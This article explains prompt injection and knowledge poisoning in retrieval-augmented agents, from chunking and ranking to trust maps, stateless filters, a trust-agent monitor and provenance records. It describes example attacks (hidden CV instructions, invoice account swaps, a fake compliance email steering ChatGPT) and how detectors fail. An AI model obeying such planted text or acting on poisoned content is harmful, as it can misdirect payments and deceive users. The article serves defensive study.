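# Prompt injection and untrusted documents in retrieval-augmented language model agents

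## How a retrieval-augmented agent reads outside documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches documents relevant to a question, from a company's files or from the web, and places them in a large language model's prompt. The model then uses them to write its answer. Developers use RAG because a model's training data ends at some date and leaves out private material, so it doesn't include this week's prices or the wording of a firm's internal travel policy.

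An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it can call tools such as a search engine or a calendar, read what they return, and act on it. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, divide an agent into the model and a "harness", the ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, carries out its tool calls and passes the results back. Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a model that takes one input and gives one output can have filters on its input and output. But an agent plans over many steps, keeps state and holds privileges on other systems, so a harmful text can take effect in more places.

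Much of what an agent reads comes from people who have no authority to instruct it. This text is untrusted input, even if its author is honest. It can cause harm through instructions meant for the model or false statements that end up in the answer. Both reach the model by the same route, which a single request can illustrate. Suppose a user asks a travel assistant when the city museum opens on Sunday and wants a visit added to the calendar.

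### From a web page to a prompt

Before the user types anything, a parser turns web pages and PDF files into plain text, and a second program cuts the text into passages, or chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) gives the usual length of a chunk as 100 to 1,000 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest 300 to 500 tokens, with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 10 to 15 per cent so that a cut does not separate a sentence from its context.

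Each of these steps can drop information a human reader would have relied on. A parser that extracts text may keep words that the page's layout hides from people, such as white letters on a white background. The embedding model handles every chunk separately, so a notice at the top of a page saying that the timetable is out of date can be in a different chunk from the timetable. Authorship is lost in the same way unless it is added to each chunk. The pipeline in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) puts the title, author and year in front of every chunk, as text.

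The choice of parser and chunker also affects which passages the agent later retrieves. Singh (2026), in *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested combinations of components on Indian government regulations with 800 questions. The best pairing of parser and chunker could not be predicted from their individual performance. Over 98 per cent of the evidence survived parsing and chunking in every combination, so the differences came almost entirely from how highly the right passage was ranked.

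The harness may first rewrite the user's question as one or more search queries. The embedding model turns each query into a vector too, and the system looks for the chunks with the closest vectors. Many systems add a keyword search, which is better at matching exact names and numbers, and then use a slower model to re-rank the candidates. Van Duijn and colleagues advise re-ranking about a hundred and giving the language model six to twelve of them. The number of chunks given to the language model is usually written *k*.

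*Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sets *k* to five in its experiments. The program joins the five chunks end to end and copies them into a template, after an instruction to answer from the context and before the user's question. The model receives the filled-in template.

In an agent, this is one turn of a longer loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that loop in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which either writes a final reply or requests a tool call. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back. For the museum request, the first pass might produce a web search, the second a calendar entry and the third a message to the user. By the third pass, the prompt contains the search results, the calendar's response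 and everything the model has written so far. Codex resends all of this with every request to the model because each request is stateless, meaning nothing carries over from the one before.

Bolin writes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and that the prompt may outgrow the context window, the amount of text a model can handle in one call. Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version. In an early implementation, the model wrote a summary and the harness used it as the new input. Anything the summary kept from a web page would then have appeared in the prompt as the model's own words.

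When retrieval happens inside the agent's loop, the agent can read a first batch of results and then decide what to search for next, so a document can also influence which documents the agent reads next. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists web search among the components that widen an agent's exposure, because it puts outside text directly into the prompt.

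### What the ranking measures

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For a query vector *q* and a document vector *d*,

$$\text{sim}(\vec{q},\vec{d}) = \frac{\vec{q}\cdot\vec{d}}{\|\vec{q}\|\,\|\vec{d}\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths, so a document doesn't score higher just because it is long. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

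Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and no single entry has an obvious meaning. A toy version with four entries shows the arithmetic. Its entries count the words *museum*, *open*, *Sunday* and *café*, so the query "When does the museum open on Sunday?" becomes (1, 1, 1, 0). Suppose the museum actually opens at ten and the store holds three short documents.

| Document | Written by | Vector | Similarity to the query |
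|---|---|---|---|
| "The museum is open on Sunday from noon." | A stranger, on a forum | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3 / (√3 · √3) = 1.00 |
| "On Sunday the museum and its café open at ten." | The museum | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 / (√3 · √4) = 0.87 |
| "The café serves lunch on Sunday." | The museum | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 1 / (√3 · √2) = 0.41 |

The false document ranks first because it addresses only the question, while the museum's sentence also mentions the café. Adding *ten* and *noon* to the list of words would lower the first two scores to 0.87 and 0.77 without changing the order. With *k* = 2, the model receives both opening times and no indication of which is correct.

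Learned embeddings match meaning far better than word counts do, but they are still scored only by comparing the document's vector with the query's. The author's name affects the score only if it appears in the text, and then only as more words to match. The score also doesn't measure whether the text is true, so a wrong answer can score as high as a right one because both are about the question.

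In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) tested whether retrievers and re-rankers can tell true text from false. They gave twelve published models, each made by further training a general language model, the opening of a passage with one true continuation and three that each contained a small factual change. In one pair, a bill before Parliament "may have been known as a Telegraph Bill" or as a Wireless Bill. The original language models typically picked the true continuation 60 to 70 per cent of the time. The retrievers made from them often scored between 25 and 35 per cent, when random guessing would score 25. The researchers then reworded the true continuations to look less like the query while keeping their meaning. On questions that one retriever and one re-ranker had previously got right, accuracy fell to around 30 per cent.

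The comparison is a little uneven because the original models chose the sentence they found most probable, whereas the retrievers chose by similarity. Everyday searches also seldom depend on a single changed word, but that can be the only difference between a true timetable and a false copy. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) reports a related difficulty with stored facts: when the retrieved items closely resemble both the query and each other, similarity may fail to tell them apart, and the paper's system falls back on looking up an exact key.

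### One sequence of tokens

Once the chunks are in the prompt, the model has to work out which parts are requests and which are reference material. The template labels its parts, but software converts the entire prompt, including the labels, into one sequence of tokens, each an integer that stands for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model then predicts what comes next. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, write that injection is possible because the operator's instructions, the retrieved documents and the user's message arrive as a single stream, and nothing at run time separates the trusted parts from the rest.

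Developers can label parts of a prompt with roles that indicate how much weight the text should have. In the interface that Codex uses, the roles for items in the initial prompt are system, developer, user and assistant, in falling order of priority. But the model receives these labels as more tokens in the same sequence, and it has learned to respect them only through training. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models judge who is speaking largely by how a text sounds, even when its label indicates a different speaker.

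Software engineers have solved a database problem that looks much like prompt injection. Programs give commands to a database in a language called SQL. If a program inserts a visitor's form entry directly into a SQL command, a visitor can type SQL into the form and get the database to run it. This attack is called SQL injection. Engineers prevent it with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the entry and sends the entry separately as a value. The database engine then cannot interpret the entry as a command, whatever it contains.

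In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that prompt injection may never get the complete fix that SQL injection got. A database engine handles commands and values differently, and parameterised queries enforce that distinction. Inside a language model, however, there is "only ever 'next token'". Engineers can train a model to rank instructions above data, put markings around the data, or scan it for suspicious requests, but David C argues that these methods all try to add the distinction to a technology that does not have it.

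David C proposes another comparison, the "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a privileged program that someone without its privileges manipulates into using them on their behalf. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes control of a minor tool the agent uses, then uses that tool to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks normal because a trusted agent carried out every action in it.

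In conventional software, a programmer can find the confusion and remove it, but David C argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can make an attack less likely and limit the damage, but if the remaining risk is too high, the task may be unsuitable for a language model. In its interim advice of August 2026, the NCSC similarly advised organisations not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

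The NCSC's argument is about guarantees. A parameterised query works for every possible entry, and no marking or training method gives a language model a comparable guarantee. Only testing can show how often a particular model gives way to a particular attack. A model could in principle become very hard to fool, and the NCSC's point would still hold.

The boundary between instructions and data would be hard to draw even for an engineer free to redesign the model. Unlike a database, which never needs to obey a form entry, an agent sometimes should follow instructions in a document, as when a user asks it to install a program using the steps in the manual. Whether a sentence in the manual counts as an instruction then depends on what the user asked for and how far the request extends. Deciding that requires interpreting language, which the model does unreliably.

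### Injected instructions and false content

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in a document or tool result so that a model reading it does something the user did not ask for. The word "indirect" distinguishes it from an attacker typing into the chat window. In the museum query, for example, a visitor might have left a comment under the opening hours asking any AI system that reads the page to reply in rhyme, and the user would then get the hours in verse. In David C's higher-stakes example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV asking the recruiter's screening system to approve it. Neither the visitor nor the applicant needs any access to the system beyond writing something it will later read.

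Knowledge poisoning means placing false content where the agent will retrieve it, to make its answer wrong. The forum post with the noon opening time is an example, if its author knew the time was false. The post contains no instruction, but the assistant reads it, tells the user that the museum opens at noon, and enters a visit for noon in the calendar. False content can therefore lead to a wrong action as well as a wrong answer, even when the agent takes only the steps the user requested.

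Published papers do not always distinguish the terms. Ahmed and colleagues use "knowledge base poisoning" for planting instructions in a document store, which is indirect prompt injection under the definitions here. Comparing success rates across papers therefore requires checking what the attacker planted.

Injected instructions and false information call for different checks. A filter that scans documents for commands will find none in the false statement "The museum is open on Sunday from noon". A model that always treats retrieved text as information only will still report noon as the opening time. Comparing documents with each other may well reveal that one gives noon and another gives ten, but it won't catch a request for rhyme, which contradicts no other document. Withholding tools from the agent limits what an injected instruction can make it do, but doesn't correct a wrong opening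 time.

In both cases, one document can affect every user whose question retrieves it, as Ahmed and colleagues point out about injection. Its author may have put it there long before the question was asked. The ranking described above also helps both, because a text written closely around an expected question tends to score well. Wu and colleagues cite security research in which a handful of planted passages was enough to steer a model's answers.

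### Who can write to each input

Neither the ranking nor the token sequence records who wrote what, so the system's builders have to keep track of it. They must first decide who may give the model instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" that assigns a level of authority to instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, gives the order as platform, developer, user and then guideline, with untrusted data ignored by default. According to a passage reproduced in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the first version, from 2024, already had models treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information. Anthropic uses "principals" to mean those whose instructions its Claude models should weigh: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end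 users.

Colleagues, suppliers and strangers write most of what a retrieval-augmented agent reads, yet they are on none of these lists. The table below shows a trust map for a typical workplace agent.

| Author | Where the text enters | May instruct the agent? | What the text is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | System prompt, the developer's own tool descriptions | Yes, within the model provider's rules | How the agent is supposed to work |
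| User | Chat messages, personal settings | Yes, within the developer's limits | What the user wants |
| Colleague | Shared drives, internal wiki, internal email | Only where the user or developer has delegated it | Matters the colleague is responsible for |
| Supplier | Invoices, catalogues, manuals, output of third-party tools | No | The supplier's own products and prices, allowing for its interest in a sale |
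| Stranger on the web | Web pages, reviews, comments, support tickets, incoming email | No | Very little, until someone has checked the source |

The last two columns are separate because a source's authority to instruct the assistant is different from the reliability of its information. The assistant should not take orders from the museum, but the museum is the best source on its own opening hours. The user may give orders and can still be wrong about the hours. A system that gave each source a single trust score would have to get one of these cases wrong.

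The table's rows are organized by author because one channel can carry text from several authors. The museum's web page contains both the museum's timetable and visitors' comments. An email tool may be the company's own software, but the messages it returns can come from anyone who knows the address. Ahmed and colleagues assume an attacker who can write to a knowledge base through legitimate routes, such as product reviews, support tickets and indexed web pages. A brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, also treats agents that deal with public channels as more exposed. A tool's output therefore has the authority of whoever wrote the text in it, often several people.

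## What an agent without stored context cannot check

The trust map rates a supplier as a good source on its own products and prices, but that rating helps only if the text came from the supplier. To check this, the agent has to compare the text with something else, such as an earlier document, a list of approved accounts or a fact the model learned in training. Many agents have very little to compare it with when a document arrives. Engineers call such agents "stateless", but they use the word for three things.

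### Three meanings of "stateless"

A language model is stateless because its weights, the numbers that training sets, stay the same from one call to the next. Bakkali and Merimi (2026), in *Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity*, a survey of software that reads documents, describe such a system as

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} P(y \mid D; \theta)$$

Here *D* is the document, *θ* is the weights, and *ŷ* is the most probable output. Processing a document does not change the weights, so the system that reads the ten-thousandth invoice is identical to the one that read the first. This is also why Codex resends its whole prompt with every request. Anthropic's developer guide *Using the Messages API* describes a test feature called message threads, which can store the conversation so that developers don't have to resend it. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and using one does not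 change the weights.

An application is stateless when it keeps no record of the documents it has handled. The developer chooses whether to keep records. Even if the model itself is stateless, a program can save each supplier's account number in a database and copy it into the prompt whenever an invoice arrives. Bakkali and Merimi are mainly concerned with applications that keep no records. If such an application reads a contract on Monday and an amendment on Tuesday, it has no record of the contract by then and cannot detect a conflict between the two.

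A stateless filter classifies each text on its own. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a free detector for prompt injection, labels a piece of text "benign" or "malicious". It handles 512 tokens at a time, and Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. The filter receives neither the user's request nor the other segments. It also doesn't use a company's supplier database to classify a text, even if that database is complete.

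### A new account for an old supplier

Suppose a company's agent pays invoices, and an email arrives from a stationery supplier the company has used for three years. According to the email, the supplier has changed banks and wants this month's invoice paid into a new account. This may be true, or it may be what Nacha (2019), the body that sets the rules for many bank transfers in the United States, calls vendor impersonation fraud: an unsolicited request, seemingly from a valid contractor, to update the contractor's payment details. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts 2025 losses from business email compromise, a broader category that includes this fraud, at $3 billion.

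An agent that sees only the email can check whether its contents are consistent with each other. It can check that the items on the invoice add up to the total. It can also check the international bank account number (IBAN), which contains two check digits calculated from the rest of the number. This catches most typing errors, but a fraudster's account number passes because the account is real. The agent can look for commands addressed to an AI system, but the email may contain none. If the email attaches an invoice with a new account number and doesn't mention the change, the agent cannot tell that the number is new.

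With the earlier account on record, the agent can compare the numbers and see the change. That is a real gain, because it can now stop and ask. But a mismatch is not a contradiction, since a supplier can use one account until October and another from November. The mismatch also appears whether the request is genuine or fraudulent. Write *m* for the mismatch, *F* for a fraudulent request to change the account and *G* for a genuine one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives

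$$\frac{P(F \mid m)}{P(G \mid m)} = \frac{P(m \mid F)}{P(m \mid G)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(G)}$$

Honest and dishonest change requests both contain a new number, so *P*(*m* | *F*) and *P*(*m* | *G*) are both 1, and the comparison does not change the odds of fraud among change requests. To tell the two kinds apart, the agent needs evidence that would differ between them.

| What the agent has | Check | If the change is genuine | If it is fraudulent |
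|---|---|---|---|
| The email alone | Is the account number valid? | Yes | Yes |
| The earlier account as well | Is it the account the company paid before? | No | No |
| A phone number saved earlier, and someone to call it | Does the supplier confirm the change? | Yes | No |

Banks and police give human staff advice that matches the last row. IC3's *Business Email Compromise The $26 Billion Scam* tells employees to verify account changes through a secondary channel or two-factor authentication. Cathay Bank tells its customers to call the number they already have on file, never one from the changed invoice. Stored records therefore reveal the change and also supply a phone number that the email's author did not choose.

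Replying to the email would be a much weaker check. JD Supra's *Wire Transfer Fraud* describes how attackers commonly break into the email system of a company or its supplier and watch for an upcoming payment. The fraudulent request can then come from the supplier's real address.

An attacker can also offer an innocent explanation for the mismatch. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that follow written guides called skills, includes a task in which the agent compares invoices with a vendor list and reports fraud. In the attacked version, a planted note attributes certain mismatches to a past bank migration, so that the agent will leave them out of its report. The agent has the correct accounts on record, but the attack targets what it concludes from the mismatches.

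*A2AS* (2025), a proposed security framework for agents, gives a similar example, in which a hidden instruction in an invoice makes an assistant replace the vendor's account with the attacker's. It suggests, among other controls, requiring human confirmation for sensitive values such as bank details. Checking which tool the agent calls would not be enough because, as *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) points out, an expected payment call can still send money to an unauthorised account.

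### Spotting a lie without the context

*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes the same difficulty for prompt injection in general. It reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories. Its example is an email attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email is written to look like a follow-up to a meeting the previous Thursday. It lists some ordinary personnel tasks and claims that the reader's assistant has full authority to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance" system. In testing, the attack worked half the time with one particular user request.

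Some developers put an "AI firewall" in front of the agent to sort incoming text into attacks and ordinary input. OpenAI writes that these systems usually miss fully developed attacks, and that spotting one amounts to "detecting a lie or misinformation, and often without necessary context".

The missing context in the example might be a calendar, which would show whether Thursday's meeting took place, or a list of approved systems, which would show whether the compliance system was on it. A filter that receives only the email has neither. OpenAI gives no detection rates for firewalls, so its remark is a report of experience rather than a measurement. OpenAI concludes that developers should also limit the damage a deceived agent can do.

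Sometimes the missing context is only the user's request, which determines whether a line in a document, such as a step in an installation manual, is a legitimate command. A filter that receives only the document must classify that line the same way whatever the user asked for. Chang and colleagues describe another gap, in which an attacker divides an attack between two web pages that are each harmless alone. A filter that inspects the pages separately may pass both.

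Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, measured what this context is worth. They built a detector that represents each sentence by two vectors joined end to end:

$$x_j = \phi(s_j)\;\|\;\big(\phi([q;s]) - \phi([q;s_{-j}])\big)$$

The function *φ* is an embedding model, *q* is the user's request, *s* is the document, and *s*₋ⱼ is the document without sentence *j*. The first vector represents the sentence by itself, and the second represents how much the sentence shifts the combined meaning of the request and document. A small classifier then uses both vectors to decide whether to delete the sentence.

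The researchers tested the detector on AgentDyn, a benchmark of long, complex tasks, with GPT-4o mini as the agent. With no attack present, the agent completed 36.7 per cent of its tasks. This fell to 28.3 per cent when they left the user's request out of the detector's input, and to 16.7 per cent when they left out the surrounding sentences. Attack success in a static test changed much less, from 3.5 per cent to 7.9 per cent without the request and 2.8 per cent without the surrounding sentences. Without context, the detector did harm mainly by deleting harmless text that the agent needed. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with shorter tasks, the three versions performed about equally well.

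Filters of this kind also have trouble with text retrieved from an agent's saved memory. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) reports that four open-source filters caught between 0.4 and 36.2 per cent of planted texts when the texts reappeared in a later session.

### What the model knows from training

An agent with no records still has what its model learned about the world in training. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, measured how well this knowledge protects an agent against a false document. They took 3,629 English questions about dated news events, had Gemini 3 Flash write a news-style passage supporting a false answer to each, and gave the questions and passages to models. For the question of whom Joe Biden picked as health secretary in December 2020, the correct answer is Xavier Becerra, but the passage names Julian Castro. The basic prompt told the models to use both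 the passage and their own knowledge, and to give the answer they believed correct if the two disagreed.

GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7 per cent of the time for events before its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, and 92.0 per cent of the time for events after it. The figures for o4-mini, another OpenAI model, were 33.9 and 80.5 per cent. Three other models adopted about 80 per cent of the false answers even for the earlier events, and 89 to 94 per cent for the later ones.

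The later events are hard because the models have almost no information of their own to check the passage against. Without a passage, the six models tested on these events answered only 1.3 to 10.0 per cent of the questions correctly. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 33.1 per cent of the time even on earlier questions that it had answered correctly without a passage.

Asking the model to check the passage made this worse for the earlier events. Lai and Huang's "Verify" prompt instructed models to check that the passage was relevant, sufficient and consistent, and then to use it as the primary basis for the answer. A fluent false passage meets all three conditions, and adoption of false answers rose from 42.7 to 74.8 per cent for GPT-5.1 and from 33.9 to 87.0 per cent for o4-mini.

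The instruction to put the passage first seems to be the main cause. On 902 of the later questions, a prompt that gave the passage priority without asking for any check raised adoption in all five models tested. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the cause. Another prompt warned that the passage might be misleading and gave priority to the model's own knowledge. For the earlier events, it recovered 82.5 to 98.9 per cent of the correct answers that the Verify prompt had displaced, depending on the model. Accuracy with true passages changed by less than one percentage point.

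That remedy works only where the model has already learned the right answer. With the same warning, o4-mini still adopted 75.2 per cent of the false answers on the 902 later questions, compared with 82.3 per cent with the basic prompt. A model that relies on its training over the documents it retrieves may also reject a true document about something that has changed since, a risk Lai and Huang acknowledge. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models have later cutoffs, but they too will lack information about events after those cutoffs.

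Private facts, such as a supplier's bank account, are unlikely to be in any training data, so a newer model will not help the invoice agent check them. Lai and Huang did not test private facts, and their passages carried no named source, so the results do not show how much a trusted or doubtful source would have affected the models' answers. Gemini 3 Flash also judged the answers. GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict on 92.0 per cent of a sample of 200, but no person reviewed the verdicts.

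### Carrying a suspicion from step to step

An agent can also gather context during a task. Singh, Pahuja and colleagues (2026) built a defence around this idea at Fujitsu, described in *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable*. A separate language model, the trust agent, inspects the main agent's work at up to five kinds of checkpoint: the user's query, the proposed action, the retrieved documents, the tool results and the final answer. At each checkpoint, it approves the content, rewrites it to remove a threat, or refuses and ends the task. It also writes a short note of anything suspicious, which it receives at the next checkpoint.

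The researchers treat the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which the true state of affairs is hidden and the decision-maker gets only indirect signs of it. Here the hidden part is whether someone is attacking. The ideal decision-maker keeps a belief state *b*, a probability for every possible state, and updates it after each observation:

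$$b_t(s') \propto O(o_t \mid s', a_{t-1}) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)$$

The sum takes the old probabilities and moves them forward, using *T*, the chance that state *s* becomes state *s′* after the last action *a*. The factor *O* then gives more weight to states that were likely to produce the new observation *o*. Nobody can list every possible state of an agent's documents and an attacker's plans, so the trust agent's note replaces the exact calculation:

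$$\Phi_t = f_\theta(\Phi_{t-1}, o_t)$$

One call to a language model, *f*, reads the old note and the new content and writes the new note, Φ. Because the note has a bounded length, the total text the trust agent reads over *K* checkpoints grows in proportion to *K*. Resending a full log each time would make it grow with *K*².

Singh and colleagues prove two propositions about such checks. One is that memory can only help an optimal policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing what to do. Let Π_Ω be the policies that use only the current observation, and Π_Φ those that also use the belief state. Let *V* be the best value any policy in a set can achieve, counting useful work and subtracting a penalty for safety violations. Then

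$$V(\Pi_\Phi) \geq V(\Pi_\Omega)$$

A policy with memory can do at least as well as one without, because it can always ignore the memory. The best policy with memory does strictly better when two histories lead to the same observation but call for different decisions. Suppose a checkpoint receives only a payment call with an account number. In one history the number came from the company's supplier database, and in another it came from an email the agent had just read. A stateless check has to treat the two calls alike, while a check with a note of where the number came from can stop the second payment. This result covers only the best possible policy, and a real language model can write a misleading note and act on it later.

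The other proposition is that repeating an identical stateless check may add nothing. Let *D*ₜ be 1 if checkpoint *t* detects the attack and 0 if it does not. If every checkpoint uses the same detector, and the attack looks the same to it each time, then every *D*ₜ equals *D*₁ and

$$P\Big(\bigcup_{t=1}^{K} \{D_t = 1\}\Big) = P(D_1 = 1)$$

Five independent checks that each caught 40 per cent of attacks would together catch 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent, whereas five copies of one check would still catch 40 per cent. A belief state can raise that rate, because weak signs from several checkpoints can add up to enough for a refusal. A check that works differently or receives different evidence can also raise it, and the proposition does not rule this out.

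The researchers tested their system on 43,774 attack cases. The table gives attack success rates with GPT-4o as the main agent.

| Attack | Without the trust agent | With it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved text ("text poisoning") | 76.5% | 15.7% | 4.87-fold |
| Text in images, read by character recognition | 22.3% | 2.0% | 11.15-fold |
| Text in images, read directly by the model | 10.1% | 5.5% | 1.84-fold |
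| Harmful requests from the user | 59.0% | 4.1% | 14.39-fold |
| Tool switching | 82.1% | 63.5% | 1.29-fold |
| Gradual corruption of the agent's reasoning | 48.5% | 8.9% | 5.45-fold |

The paper's main result, a 6.5-fold average reduction, weights each row equally, although tool switching makes up about a third of the cases. The paper's "text poisoning" consists of planted instructions and attempts to change the model's persona, so it is indirect prompt injection. The results do not show how well the trust agent would handle a plain false statement, such as a wrong bank account.

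Singh and colleagues measured the note's contribution by rerunning the text-poisoning attacks without it. With checks at all five points, 56.7 per cent of attacks succeeded without the note and 30.3 per cent with it. When they kept the note but checked only the final answer, 43.9 per cent succeeded. The full system's 30.3 per cent is almost twice the 15.7 per cent in the main results, so the comparison is better evidence that the note helped than of how much it helped. The comparison also doesn't test the proposition about repeated checks, because the researchers never measured a single stateless check. They assumed that the proposition applied and gave the single check the same 56.7 per cent.

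The trust agent helped least against tool switching, in which planted text steers the agent to a plausible but wrong tool. Singh and colleagues explain that even a check with the whole history can fail to distinguish an attacked run from an ordinary one. As with the bank account, remembering more evidence does not change the odds when that evidence is equally likely under both explanations. They recommend fixed rules for these cases, such as lists of permitted tools.

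The main agents were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, all of roughly the GPT-4o generation and far behind current models. With the defence on, text poisoning attacks succeeded 7.5 to 31.5 per cent of the time, depending on the main model. GPT-4o was both the trust agent and the judge of every outcome except tool switching, where a program compared the agent's choice of tool with the correct one. The researchers reviewed 750 of the verdicts by hand and agreed with more than 95 per cent of them. They did not test adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it.

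The defence had almost no effect on the quality of ordinary answers, but it raised the average response time from 2.59 to 8.64 seconds. The trust agent's note also starts empty with every new query. If the invoice agent reads the supplier's email on Monday and a user asks it to pay the bill on Thursday, the suspicion noted on Monday is lost unless the application saved it in memory that lasts across sessions.

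## Checking where a document comes from before using it

The builders of a document store can record who wrote each text and how it arrived while that evidence is still available, much as a company saves its stationery supplier's phone number before it needs to call. This record, called the text's provenance, doesn't show whether the text is true, but it gives the agent something besides the wording to judge it by.

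### Which sources may enter

An agent can retrieve from a curated store, which holds only documents that someone has chosen and reviewed, or search the open web, which has something on almost any question. As Iceland prepared for its August 2026 referendum on resuming accession talks with the European Union, *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers the public's questions about the EU.

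The curated store held about 670 articles, which experts had written and editors had approved between 2011 and 2013. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from the store and once by web search. Five social science students with a background in European affairs then reviewed 449 of the answers and flagged any cited source they thought unfit.

| | Curated store | Open web search |
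|---|---|---|
| Answer addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| At least one cited source flagged | 6% | 35% |
| Possible reasons for a flag | Outdated | Untrustworthy or irrelevant |
| Relevant sources, among answers that addressed the question | 78% | 65% |
| Publishable after minor edits, among the same answers | 87% | 72% |

The two flag rates measure different faults, so they don't show how much more trustworthy the store was. The web figure is still informative by itself, since 87 of the 110 web flags were for untrustworthiness. The store's weakness was coverage, because its articles predate the 2026 debate. Most answers from the store that failed to address the question included a statement that the material was insufficient, which is a fairly safe way for a public service to fail.

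Reading the web answers would not have exposed most of the bad sources. Answers with a flagged source did not differ significantly from the others in how well they addressed the question, stayed in scope or avoided invented facts.

Asking the model to choose better sources had little effect either. The web-search prompt listed preferred domains. In a separate experiment, 21 per cent of citations went to those domains with the list and 12 per cent without it. A builder who wants to restrict sources therefore has to enforce the restriction in the search tool's code. Einarsson and colleagues are wary of strict lists because such lists give editorial power to whoever maintains them. They also suggest adding the service's own archive to the preferred sources, so that web answers can fall back on reviewed articles.

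These figures come from one service in one configuration. The live system never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster, in its 287 web answers, but a nearly identical setup cited it 50 times in each half of the domain-list experiment. Reviewers also knew which method had produced each answer, and most flags reflect one person's judgment.

### Who may write to an approved source

An approved domain can include writers who haven't been approved. Vísir is a mainstream Icelandic news portal that most of the public considers politically independent, yet reviewers flagged it eight times. Every flag for untrustworthiness was for an opinion piece by a member of the public. Vísir publishes these pieces in a separate section from its news, so a rule that admitted only the news section would have avoided those flags. The museum's website needs a similar rule that admits the timetable but not the visitors'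 comments.

Builders who control the document store can also limit who may make which changes. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, study "knowledge packs", bundles of text that update an assistant running offline on a small device. Contributors sign their changes with secret keys. The holder of one kind of key may add new chunks, but changing an existing chunk requires signatures from several editors. The device also tracks version numbers so an attacker cannot bring back a text the publisher has withdrawn.

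A company could treat its supplier records this way and require two finance employees to approve a new bank account. An attacker who took over one employee's login then couldn't overwrite the old account number, but they could still add a new document with a different number, and the agent might retrieve both.

### What to record at entry

For each document it admits, the software can save a short record. The museum's timetable might have this one:

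| Field | Entry for the timetable | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Web address, fetched by the company's crawler | Fetching the page again to check it |
| Author | City museum, according to the page | Deciding what the text is good evidence of |
| Dates | Date on the page and date of retrieval | Preferring the newer of two timetables |
| Hash | A fingerprint of the text | Detecting changes made inside the store |
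| Signature | None | Confirming who issued the text, where one exists |
| Original file | A saved copy, with the parser's version | Extracting the text again with a better parser |

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, and changing even one comma produces a different number. Someone who can rewrite both the text and its hash can hide a change, so the hashes should be stored separately, with tighter access.

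The record should also distinguish details the software observed directly, such as the address the crawler fetched, from claims in the document's own text, which usually include the author's name.

When the chunker splits a document, it has to copy the document's provenance record, or a pointer to it, to every chunk. An author's name at the top of the chunk's text helps the model, but a stranger can forge one by typing "Author: City Museum" at the top of a forum post. A separate field that only the company's software can fill in can't be forged this way, and the harness can use it to filter chunks before the model reads them. Each chunk also needs its own hash, because a hash of the whole document can't verify a single chunk.

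If a museum's web page has a timetable followed by visitor comments, and its chunks overlap, the chunk at the end of the timetable may include the first comment, which would then be attributed to the museum. Splitting a page by author before chunking it, with no overlap between authors, prevents this.

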